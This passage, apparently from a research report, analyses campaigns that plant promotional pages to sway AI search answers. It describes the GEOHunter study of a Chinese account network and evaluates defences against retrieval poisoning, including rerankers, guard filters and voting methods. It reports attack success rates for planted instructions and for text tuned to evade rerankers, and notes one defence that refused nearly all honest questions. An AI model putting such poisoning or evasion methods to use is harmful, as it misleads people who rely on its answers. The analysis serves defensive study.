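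Even that check caught only 22% of 1,776 StealthRank strings. Ordinary product listings contain part numbers and abbreviations that a model also predicts badly, so Yu and colleagues set a high cutoff to avoid flagging them. A lower cutoff suited to these products would have caught more, but they could find it only by looking at the test data.

The method also fails against fluent text, because a language model writes by choosing likely words, which gives its text low perplexity. In Nimase and colleagues' comparison, the main fluent attacks and rewrites all made the description more predictable than the original. Yu and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on their persuasive attacks, and it caught 3% to 5% of them.

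The reverse test, flagging text that is unusually predictable, amounts to looking for AI writing, which now appears on about a quarter of the web's pages, including many honest ones. Chu and colleagues trained a classifier on perplexity measurements, and its F1 score was 0.781, barely above the 0.770 for flagging every page.

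## Detecting a coordinated campaign across accounts

A campaign needs many planted articles, and comparing them can reveal which accounts promote the same products at the same time. Lian Yunbo told Beijing Youth Daily that a single article may seem to be routine marketing, and that only the whole batch shows that the articles serve one plan. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons in *GEOHUNTER* to map a commercial GEO operation in China, starting from two articles they had bought.

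### From two purchased articles to 3,755 accounts

The researchers invented a company and ordered two articles about it from a GEO vendor. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts written posts, and on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. These are the only articles in the study that the researchers know were paid for.

A placement has to name its client, so the researchers wrote a program, GEOHunter, that follows client names from one account to the next:

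1. The program collects an account's past articles, and a language model picks out names that look like clients.
2. It keeps a name only if it refers to one company or product, appears exactly as other placements print it, is what the article is selling, and is rare in ordinary writing. A nationally known brand fails the last test because many people write about it for their own reasons.
3. It searches the platform for each remaining name and lists every account that has used the name in a title.
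4. It checks those accounts for signs of coordination. Accounts that pass join the network, and the program goes back to step 1 with them.

To join, an account must have posted in 2025 or later and show at least one of three signs.

| Sign | What counts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several clients | The account has posted for at least two clients | A reviewer covers many brands |
| Copied titles | Another account has used the same or a very similar title for the same client | Both reprinted a press release |
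| Same-day bursts | At least two other accounts posted about the same client within a day | The client launched a product |

The accounts in the Fudan team's $14 purchase, which had posted about unrelated businesses, would probably have shown the first sign.

The search could go on indefinitely, so the researchers set a stopping rule. For each search that returns at least five accounts, they calculate

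$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{new network accounts}}{\text{all accounts returned}}$$

and they stop when the average yield of the last five searches falls below 15%. If those searches had yields of 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the average would be 12% and the search would end. The final averages were 9.2% on Bilibili, 3.3% on Baidu's platform Baijiahao and 6.5% on 360kuai.

By then GEOHunter had accepted 3,755 accounts: 2,397 on Bilibili, 1,067 on Baijiahao and 291 on 360kuai. Tang and colleagues collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts to analyse. Those accounts had published 732,627 articles, of which the researchers classified 466,357 as placements.

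### Ordinary products and accounts without readers

Earlier studies found that Chinese search spam mostly promoted gambling, pornography, counterfeit goods and other illicit trade. In this network, 96% of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary products and services. Consumer goods made up 36% and health products 17%, followed by finance, beauty and education. GEO vendors also advertised themselves in 2,628 of the network's placements.

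The main format was the listicle, an article that ranks or recommends products in answer to a question such as which liver tablets are best. On Bilibili, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. (This and the other Bilibili trend figures exclude accounts that mainly publish carmakers' press releases.) Most of the rise came from new accounts. Among 211 accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share of listicles rose only from 7% to 10%. A platform that checked its existing accounts for changes in style would therefore have missed most of the shift.

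Many accounts used names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, and they mixed their placements with reposted news and company announcements. On Bilibili, the median network account had nine followers, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine outlets the researchers found there. An outlet-style name with very few followers is therefore a useful warning sign on Bilibili, but it is less useful on Baijiahao, where the median network account had thousands of followers.

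Posting history was more revealing than an account's age. On Bilibili, 68% of the accounts had published a placement as their first article, and 96% had published one within 90 days of their first article. A rule that exempted old accounts would have missed 250 that had posted nothing until 2024 or later, and another 69 that had resumed posting after at least a year of silence.

Operators seem to replace accounts often. Of the accounts that began posting in 2025, 56% published no placements in the last 60 days of the data. A small group of 116 accounts, mostly on Baijiahao, published 27.5% of all placements.

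### Testing whether accounts post together

Tang and colleagues considered a campaign over when a client went more than 30 days without a new placement. Among clients with at least 50 placements, each client's longest campaign typically lasted about six months. A bicycle brand had 1,185 placements on 188 accounts between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of these placements described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king.

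Two accounts that post often may sometimes promote the same client in the same week by chance. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many of the weeks in which an account promoted a client were weeks in which another account promoted it too. They then shifted each account's calendar forward or back by a random number of weeks, moving any weeks that fell off one end to the other. This keeps each account's pattern of activity but breaks any alignment between accounts.

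On Bilibili, the median client had 61.5% of weeks in common, compared with 29.4% after the shifts. The overlap was larger than chance would explain for 98 of 175 clients, or 84 after correcting for multiple tests. With the same correction, this was true of only 16 of 106 clients on Baijiahao and none of 124 on 360kuai, so the evidence for synchronised weeks comes mostly from Bilibili.

The test is also partly circular, because GEOHunter had included some accounts because they posted on the same day as others. When the researchers removed accounts included only for this reason, 101 of 174 clients still passed. This answers much of the objection, but accounts with both same-day bursts and another sign remained in the test.

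Copying between platforms was faster and more regular. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles. Within a pair, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first, compared with 282 days if each copy's date were drawn at random from the client's placements on that platform. The Bilibili account that published one of the purchased articles was paired with a similarly named Baijiahao account. Of the Baijiahao account's 17 articles, 16 shared a title with an article on the Bilibili account, with a median gap of half a minute.

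### What changed after the broadcast

The March 2026 consumer-rights broadcast featured ranked lists. On Bilibili, titles containing a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

The bicycle campaign kept using rankings until the end of August. In early September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many claimed to correct misleading rankings or AI answers and described the brand's "real" standing. The change coincided with a regulator's bulletin about malicious GEO marketing, but the data can't show whether the bulletin caused it. A filter for ranking titles would have caught at most nine of the 80 articles. A list of accounts that had posted rankings for the brand in August would have included 16 of the 27 accounts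 that posted the new titles.

### Estimating how many accounts the search missed

The stopping rule shows that further searches were finding little, but not how much was left to find. Tang and colleagues estimated the amount left by capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see all at once.

Suppose a search for one client's name finds 60 accounts and a search for another's finds 50, with 20 accounts in both. The second search found a third of the accounts known from the first. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 accounts are a third of the total:

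$$\frac{60 \times 50}{20} = 150$$

The two searches found 90 different accounts, so they covered 60% of the estimated network.

With hundreds of searches, the researchers used a version called Chao2, which relies on how many accounts turned up only once or twice. If *D* is the number of accounts found, *Q*<sub>1</sub> the number that exactly one search found and *Q*<sub>2</sub> the number that exactly two found, the estimated total is roughly

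$$D + \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

Finding many accounts only once suggests that many others have been missed. For example, if 40 of 90 known accounts were found once and 20 were found twice, about 40 more remain undetected.

GEOHunter found 2,397 accounts on Bilibili, about 66% of an estimated 3,639. It found an estimated 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. These percentages are probably too high because GEOHunter took its search names from accounts it had already found. Its searches therefore tended to lead back to the same accounts, and the extra overlap lowers the estimated total. The method also can't count accounts that never put a searched name in a title.

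### How accurate the labels are

To test the membership rule, one person read the article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the coordination signs and judged which belonged to the network.

| | Person judged it part of the network | Person judged it ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| GEOHunter accepted it | 60 | 5 |
| GEOHunter rejected it | 5 | 2 |

GEOHunter's precision and recall are both 60/65, or 92.3%. On this sample, a rule that accepted every account would have had nearly the same precision, 90.3%, and a recall of 100%. GEOHunter wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, but seven is too few to give a reliable false-positive rate, as the researchers acknowledge.

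Recall also depends on the mix of accounts in the sample. GEOHunter rejected about a tenth of the accounts in this test but a third of the recently active accounts it found on Bilibili. If five in seven of all the rejected accounts belonged to the network, recall would be about 72%. Precision is a better guide, and based on that figure, most accounts on the list probably belong there.

The article labels are less certain. A person agreed with 89% of the labels on 153 Bilibili articles, but most of the articles were placements, so two people guessing "placement" most of the time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

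$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The reported κ of 0.52 implies that the labels would agree about 77% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was only about halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

Only 11% of the placements have a known client's name in the title. The researchers labelled the rest from the format of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. They labelled half of all the placements from title format alone. This may inflate the share of listicles, because a ranking in the title could both mark an article as paid and count it as a listicle. The labelling method is less likely to explain the sharp rise between 2024 and 2025, since the same rules applied to both years.

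Payment is known only for the two purchased articles and inferred for the rest. Tang and colleagues point out that a client may have bought "distribution" without knowing how the vendor would do it. The accounts may also belong to more than one vendor. If a client hires two agencies, a search for its name leads from one agency's accounts to the other's.

### Honest publishing that looks coordinated

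Press releases can produce all three signs. A carmaker sends the same announcement to dozens of motoring sites, which publish it under the same title on the same day, and each site covers several carmakers. GEOHunter accepted many such accounts. The researchers excluded 345 of them from their study of trends, but the headline figures of 1,985 accounts and 466,357 placements still include them.

The random-shift test shows that the accounts were responding to something in common, but not whether it was an agency's schedule or something innocent like a product launch. If Tarn launches a new health band, technology writers may all cover it in the same week, and shifting their calendars would remove that overlap too. Even two accounts that publish the same articles half a minute apart may belong to one honest publisher that uses both platforms.

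An investigator can look for the original press release and check whether the articles credit it. They can also check whether the posts continue through months without news about the client, and whether the same accounts move together from Tarn's band to liver tablets and then to visa advice. A motoring site has an obvious reason to cover five carmakers, but moves between such unrelated subjects are harder to explain.

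### Tracing citations back to the network

To find out whether the articles reached AI answers, the researchers built a second program, GEOProbe. In October 2026 they asked nine assistants ten buyers' questions, usually three times each, and collected 254 answers. Nine questions were about products or services the network promoted, and the tenth asked which GEO vendor was best. For the first nine, the researchers could open 1,580 different cited pages. They counted the network's share at three levels, each including the one before.

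| Level | A page counts if | Share of cited pages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A known network account published it | 4.5% | Misses copies on other sites |
| Extended | Its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | Includes a few genuine news reports |
| Broad | It names the client anywhere in its title or text | 20% | Includes all honest coverage of the client |

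Suppose a network account publishes an article recommending the Tarn band. The original article counts at the strict level, and a copy on a news portal counts at the extended level. An independent laboratory's critical review of the band counts only at the broad level, although Tarn had nothing to do with it. The true share probably lies between the strict and broad figures. Removing genuine outlets and false matches lowered the strict figure to 3.9% and the extended figure to 5.8%.

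The average also combines assistants with very different strict shares. Baidu's Wenxin had a strict share of 18%, or about 60 of its 338 pages, out of roughly 70 pages at that level across all assistants. The strict share for the other assistants combined was only about 1%. Wenxin often cites Baijiahao, while most of the others cited copies of the network's content on other sites.

Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant they tested cites pages attributable to the network. For ChatGPT, this conclusion depends entirely on the broad level, where its share was 16%. None of the pages it cited qualified at the strict or extended level, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT cited the network. The ChatGPT answers also came from old GPT-4o models through another company's interface, so they are a poor guide to the current product.

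These percentages don't apply to shopping questions in general, because the researchers chose subjects that the network had targeted and phrased their questions like the titles of its articles.

### Why 52% is not the effect of the placements

In a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked one question about each client's category. Eight assistants gave 334 usable answers, naming the client in 52% of them and a leading brand outside the network in 68%.

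These figures don't measure the effect of the placements, because the researchers had no baseline for how often the assistants would have named the clients without them. The results for the leading brands can't serve as that baseline, because they only show how well-known competitors fare. With only 14 questions, the 16-point gap between clients and leaders could also be due to chance.

Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food. Clients with more placements did not appear more often, either in this test or in a separate test of 40 clients. This casts doubt on vendors' promises but doesn't prove that placements fail, because a brand that assistants rarely name has more reason to buy more of them.

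In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and 15% of answers that didn't. Planted pages could cause that difference, but so could the client's popularity, since a popular brand tends to appear in both web pages and answers. An investigator could separate the two effects by giving the same model the saved pages with and without the network's articles and comparing its answers.

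Some answers clearly repeated the network's material. Wenxin used the "one king and four queens" hierarchy in two of three answers about road bikes. In 21 of 25 answers about which GEO vendors were good, assistants named at least one vendor that the network promoted. But Google AI Overviews attributed the bicycle brand's title to commercial promotion. Assistants also mentioned a stock-advice firm's regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers about whether the firm was reliable.

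### Who can see the pattern

GEOHunter worked best on Bilibili because anyone could read an account's full article history there. The researchers collected at most 1,000 recent articles from most Baijiahao accounts, and 360kuai showed no more than 500. Outsiders also can't see which accounts share a device or who deleted a post, and they can't read the contracts between clients and vendors. Platforms may hold the device records and deleted posts. Assistant providers know which pages their systems retrieved, including pages they never cited.

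Reddit combines such private data with the work of volunteer moderators. It told The Verge (*Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*) that it evaluates new accounts and looks for coordination across accounts and conversations, but would not name the signals it uses because that might help people evade them. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026. That figure covers all spam, and nobody knows how much the systems missed. Moderators made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025.

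Moderators rely heavily on posting history. In a thread on r/SkincareAddiction, one user recommended a brand of acne spray in what looked like an ordinary comment, but the user's profile showed praise for the same spray in other skincare communities and in threads about unrelated products. Moderators of r/indieheads, a music community, told The Verge that in one week they had found four accounts that they believe belonged to record labels, because the accounts had only discussed those labels' artists.

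This method is becoming harder to use because Reddit now lets users hide their posting history. PPC Land's *reddit at 21 huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily* reports that moderators have seen bot farms use the feature to avoid detection. Reading the comments themselves helps less. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that planted text is hard to distinguish from a real user's because real users also recommend good restaurants.

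Some communities have restricted whole subjects instead. When the moderators of r/biohackers banned peptide posts, they wrote that "companies are using us" to influence AI search, according to Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026). The ban also covers hormone replacement therapy, but Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads. A community for business software banned posts promoting such products in June, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*. In the cholesterol thread that ended with a link to an app, the moderator also believes bots posted comments in a planned sequence.

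404 Media reports that Wikipedia editors have noticed a similar flood of promotional material, but it gives no count. Neither the editors' reports nor the moderators' show how often the material changed an AI answer. Moderators usually can't confirm who runs an account, so some of their suspicions may be wrong.

In a marketing experiment, the AI-search monitoring company Otterly built four Reddit communities and generated artificial engagement in them. Tousseyn (2026) reports in *Reddit GEO in 2026* that Reddit removed all four at once for content manipulation, along with 240 posts that AI systems had cited 474 times. Removing linked communities together can therefore take down far more material than judging posts one by one, but here the posts had already reached AI answers.

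Stricter policing also affects honest sellers. The moderators of r/indieheads now let record labels take part if they identify themselves, and dozens have signed up. Maya Adivi, who moderates r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that lesser-known brands are often the worst offenders, and that she has become more suspicious of small brands though she would like to see more of them.

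## Filtering and weighting sources so that planted pages count for less

A search provider can reduce a page's influence without proving that someone planted it. The provider can favour some kinds of site, reorder the results, remove passages before the model reads them, or limit how much one page can affect the answer. Most of these defences also penalise some legitimate pages, because they often look like planted ones.

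### Trusting some kinds of site more than others

The provider can begin by weighting pages according to where they appear. It can simply block sites with user-generated content, as the Cornell Tech team did, or put editorial pages first, as in FORGE. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a softer method, in which researchers give each type of source a reliability score by hand and use it to adjust the search ranking. On a collection of 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the average for retrieved adversarial documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28.

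Source weighting therefore improved the results much more than it protected them from planted pages, though the test was very small. The method relies on planted pages appearing on the less trusted kinds of site. A seller can get around this by buying a placement on a news portal, because the placed page then receives the portal's score. Weighting also reduces the influence of a patient forum or a new review site, even if everything on it is true.

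### What an ordinary reranker stops

Many AI search systems already use a reranker to improve their results. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested whether the reranker also keeps out planted text. They took 500 questions from each of three public collections. For each question, they chose a false answer and added five documents supporting it. The search returned 100 candidates, and the reranker, trained only on honest material, passed five to the model.

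The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to questions from one of the collections.

| Planted text | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Older attack that includes a copy of the question | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Fluent false article with no search tricks | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| Text adapted to what rerankers favour | 91.8% | 63.0% |
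| Adapted text with small edits tuned on the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Without an attack, the reranker raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%. Part of its protection against attacks came from adding the question to every candidate document before scoring, which cancelled the advantage of planted documents that already contained the question.

The fluent false article is the closest to what a seller would publish, and the reranker reduced its success by only a quarter. A reranker scores relevance, and a false article can be entirely relevant. When the attacker knew about the reranker and adapted the text to it, even one document with the tuned edits produced the false answer 58.6% of the time. These questions had one right answer and the models were small, so the rates are a poor guide to shopping advice from a current chatbot.

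### A reranker trained to demote optimized pages

A provider can also train the reranker to recognise optimized pages. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can rewrite one of the candidate pages but can't control the search, the reranker or the model. The rewritten page keeps its original facts, so checking them would not expose the manipulation. The defender can change the reranker and the model's instructions but can't retrain the model.

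Their defence, GEO Defender, has two stages. The first adds a small trainable component to an existing reranker. If π<sub>0</sub> is the share of ranking weight that the original reranker gives a page and π<sub>θ</sub> the share after training, the change is

$$r = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}$$

Suppose training cuts a rewritten page's share from 30% to 6% and raises an honest page's share from 20% to 28%. In natural logarithms, the changes are −1.61 and 0.34, a gap of 1.95. Two terms in the training objective widen this gap, one comparing the rewritten page with its original version and the other comparing it with another relevant page. A third term discourages the reranker from treating the two honest pages differently.

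The second stage gives the model a written list of rules for using sources. Another model produces the list by comparing answers in which the first model resisted the rewritten page with answers in which it relied on that page or rejected honest ones. The rules cover when to use a page normally, when to keep it as a fallback and when to ignore it.

Li and colleagues built both stages from 36 examples of three GEO methods, then tested them on 616 examples of seven methods. In each test, one of ten candidate pages was a rewrite, and the model read five of the ten. Averaged over five models, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The page's influence on the answer text, which another model scored from 0 to 100, fell from 36.0 to 3.9.

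Results for GPT-5.5 show what each stage contributes. The last column measures how much the answers used honest pages. An answer based only on unedited pages scores 100%.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Influence score | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 31.1 | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 36.4% | 20.9 | 71.7% |
| Trained reranker only | 10.1% | 6.6 | 98.8% |
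| Written rules only | 10.4% | 5.3 | 78.0% |
| Both stages | 5.0% | 3.1 | 86.7% |

The reranker alone gives most of the protection and keeps the largest amount of honest evidence in use. Adding the rules halves the number of attacks that still succeed, but the model also uses less of the honest evidence.

The defence can also penalize accurate pages, which these results don't show. The rewritten page is as accurate as the original, but Li and colleagues count every use of it as a successful attack, without subtracting how often answers used the original. If a hospital's leaflet on heart-rate sensors appeared in 20% of answers before someone optimized it and 6% afterwards, that would count as a success for the defence, although readers would see a good source less often. The defence is easier to justify when a provider has other evidence that a site is manipulative.

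The seven GEO methods came from earlier work, so none was designed to get past this defence. A seller could keep revising a page until it ranked well on the defended system. The test also used only one rewritten page per question, but an agency can supply several.

### Removing passages before the model reads them

Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) include honest optimization in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, which makes a defence's side effects easier to measure. They took questions with five web pages each and had a model write two optimized versions of one page, only one of which contained a false claim. After automated quality checks and human review, 247 questions remained. A search step split the pages into passages and gave the best 12 to one of three open models.

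A second model scored each answer 1 if it stated the false claim without qualification, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. "Attack success" in the table is the average of these scores.

| Defence | Attack success | Passages removed, distorted version | Passages removed, honest optimized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | | |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
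| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 10.3% | 2.2% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters that screen for harmful or prohibited content, and a calmly worded false claim about a product contains none. A fourth defence, NeMo Self-Check, prompts the model to check whether the retrieved passages support its answer. This helps little here because the planted page does support the false claim. Attacks still succeeded 51.1% of the time with two of the models.

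Zheng and colleagues trained C-GEO Guard to distinguish distorted rewrites from honest ones, using questions they had rejected for the benchmark. The guard removed 10.3% of about 2,780 passages, or slightly more than one per question. This rate looks low because it covers nearly everything the models read, including the four unedited pages. Answers based on honest pages stayed about as accurate as before.

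The paired design also shows when a defence only appears to work. With Llama 4, NeMo cut attack success to 0.4%. But when none of the pages had been edited, it refused to answer 98.4% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 1.8%.

Zheng and colleagues also report that Granite Guardian could strengthen an attack. In their test with Llama 4, 74 answers got worse and 57 improved. They attribute the worse answers to the filter removing honest passages that contradicted the false claim. That can't explain most of the cases, because the filter removed only about 17 of 2,780 passages (0.61%). Most of the changes probably came from variation in the answers or their scoring. In principle, though, a filter could still help an attacker by removing the one page that corrects a false claim.

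C-GEO Guard reduced attack success less when the researchers produced the text with an independently written set of instructions. The success rate fell from 50.6% to 34.4%, a relative reduction of 32%, compared with 47% in the original test of the same model. The researchers didn't test the guard against text written to evade it or against several distorted pages at once.

### One answer per page, then a vote

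When a model reads all its pages together, one page can change how it treats the others. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by having the model answer from each page separately and then combining the answers. It doesn't need to identify the planted page, because one page can spoil only one of the separate answers.

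The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose the search returns *k* pages and a seller plants *k*′ of them, pushing out the *k*′ lowest-ranked honest pages. Among the honest pages that remain, let *v*<sub>1</sub> be the number of votes for the leading answer and *v*<sub>2</sub> the number for the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

because even if every planted page backs the runner-up, it cannot catch up. This holds whatever the planted pages contain.

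In a hypothetical set of ten pages about health bands, five recommend a band called Aster, two recommend Brill and three make no recommendation. A company called Tarn then plants pages that recommend its own band.

| Planted pages | Aster | Brill | Tarn | No recommendation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Aster |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Aster |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Aster |
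| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Aster |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Tarn |

With one planted page, Aster leads Brill by three votes among the honest pages, so it is guaranteed to win. With two, it leads by only two votes and is no longer guaranteed to win, because both planted pages could recommend Brill and create a tie. Tarn wins with only four of the ten pages because the honest pages disagree and some recommend nothing.

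Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the pages. On questions about current events, with ten passages each, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever one planted passage contained. Ordinary RAG had no such guarantee.

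Xiang and colleagues' method can also group pages before the model answers. This gives the model more context for each answer, but if ten pages are grouped in pairs, one planted page spoils one answer in five instead of one in ten.

The method works only if useful honest pages outnumber planted ones. In a data void, there may be no useful honest pages. For example, every page about the Apollo-9 would have counted in its favor.

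### Copies are not independent votes

In the example, Tarn needs four pages in the same set of results. If one page in ten were planted and each were placed independently, four or more would appear together for only about 1.3% of questions. But agencies publish in batches, and if planted pages always appeared in groups of four, the same overall share would put four of them in the results for 25% of questions. A defence that works against scattered bad pages may therefore fail against a campaign.

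The provider needs to count one vote per independent source rather than per site, because agencies spread their articles across sites. If all four Tarn articles repeat one press release, they should count once, and Aster would win by three votes to one. The same rule would count ten newspapers carrying one news agency report as a single source, which is also correct, since only one reporter checked the story.

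A provider could group pages this way using the traces described earlier, such as matching titles, shared mistakes and accounts that post the same article minutes apart. Reworded copies are harder to group. A seller could also commission separate reviews with different invented tests, which would look independent even though one company paid for them all.

### Later versions of the vote

Reducing each page to keywords loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose pages. Software compares every pair of answers and marks the contradictions. It then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. The model reads those pages together.

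The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, one of which contained hidden instructions in the attack tests.

| Method | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, top page planted | Biography quality, no attack | Biography quality, tenth page planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 81 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 | 79 |

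ReliabilityRAG avoided nearly all of RobustRAG's loss in quality. Its main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that the software usually detects when an honest answer and a planted one conflict. This detection works for a question such as which car sold best last year, but less well for recommendations, because "Tarn makes a good band" doesn't contradict "Aster makes a good band".

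Shen and colleagues also treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability. In a test with 50 pages, their method still performed fairly well when up to 40% were planted, but the planted pages were always the lowest-ranked ones. Under the paper's default weights, the bottom 20 pages together get less than 4% of the total, while the top page alone gets about 10%. A seller who reaches first place is therefore a much bigger problem, and FORGE found that the top result was user-generated more than half the time.

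Defenses of this kind commonly assume that few of the retrieved pages are planted. The default test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method that combines small samples of the retrieved texts, includes one poisoned text among eight. In tests by Yang and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%. Their other figures imply that about four of the five pages the model read were planted, so a vote among those pages could not have been expected to work. RobustRAG also increased the time for 100 questions from 3.4 minutes to 25.3, a serious drawback for a chatbot that has to reply in seconds.

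### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When the earlier defences fail, a provider has to find the text responsible and remove it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called RAGOrigin, which starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. (This is a different Zhang from the two cited earlier.)

1. RAGOrigin ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups, usually of five.
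2. It asks the model to answer from each group in turn, stopping when half the groups tested have reproduced the wrong answer and half haven't.
3. It scores every text in those groups.
4. It divides the texts into two clusters by score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as responsible.

If the first group reproduces the error and the second doesn't, the search stops after ten texts. If the first two groups both reproduce it, the search continues through two more groups that don't, for a total of 20 texts. The search can catch planted texts that ranked too low to affect this answer but might affect the next one.

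RAGOrigin scores each text by averaging three measurements, adjusted to the same scale: how similar the text is to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and how likely the text makes the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on 15 attacks, including three designed to evade it, and report high accuracy on all of them.

The provider has to establish that the answer was poisoned before using RAGOrigin, because the method divides texts into two clusters and always produces a suspect group, even if the model made the mistake on its own. The method also relies on honest reports. A company could report a true but unwelcome answer as false, and RAGOrigin would find the pages that support that answer. Even when it correctly identifies the text that caused an answer, it doesn't show who wrote the text or why.

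Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the planted answer before the model replies. Their method, TRACE, measures how much each token in a retrieved page affects the probability that the model begins with "Yes, the answer is:". If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's numerical representation of a token and *y* is that opening phrase, then

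$$\text{influence}(x_i) = \left\| \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \right\|_2$$

A large value means a small change to the token would change the probability a lot. TRACE takes the most influential tokens from each page, ignoring common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears on several pages, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase in place of the opening. It raises an alarm if influential words recur across pages this time too. The phrase it finds is often the attacker's chosen answer.

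With balanced settings on three models, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned result sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. If one question in 50 had poisoned results, about seven alarms in eight would be false. The false alarm rate rose to 39% in tests on 17 questions where at least three honest pages supported the right answer. Seventeen questions are too few for a precise rate, but the problem follows from the design, because TRACE looks for agreement and can't determine whether the sources are independent.

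A product that reviewers independently like could therefore look like an attack. At the same balanced settings, a single planted page could go undetected, because the suspicious phrase has to appear on at least four pages. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an outside investigator can use it only on open models.

### Paying sellers in visibility for supported facts

Sellers have a reason to look for ways around all these defences. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) proposes changing what sellers gain by editing a page. It models a repeated game in which a seller sees the platform's current rule and rewrites a page. The platform then compares the old and new versions and updates its rule.

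In one model, a penalty for manipulation becomes less useful when good pages also show signs of optimization, because it pushes down useful evidence too. The best penalty is then smaller, and sometimes zero. Sellers have little reason to improve their pages, and the platform has little reason to keep penalizing manipulation.

Their mechanism, VCR, adds a reward. A language model counts the facts that the new version makes more prominent and the old version supports. If *n* is that count, the platform changes the page's suspicion score to

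$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}} - \lambda \min(c_{\max},\; c\,n)$$

where *c* is the credit per fact, *c*<sub>max</sub> the most a page can earn and λ the strength of the reward. Suppose Tarn's rewritten page has a suspicion score of 0.40 and brings forward three supported facts, including battery life and weight. With a credit of 0.10 per fact, a cap of 0.25 and λ equal to 1, the score falls to 0.15. Phrases such as "expert-recommended" earn nothing unless the old page supports them. The platform then places pages with lower scores earlier in what the model reads.

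Xu and colleagues report that VCR beat three other defences in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Their main measure is hard to interpret, however. It adds the share of visibility that the defence takes away to the change in the seller's visibility from its original level. If *g*<sub>0</sub> is visibility before rewriting, *g<sub>a</sub>* visibility after rewriting and *g<sub>d</sub>* visibility with the defence, then

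$$\text{Net} = \frac{g_a - g_d}{g_a} + \frac{g_d - g_0}{g_0} = g_d\left(\frac{1}{g_0} - \frac{1}{g_a}\right)$$

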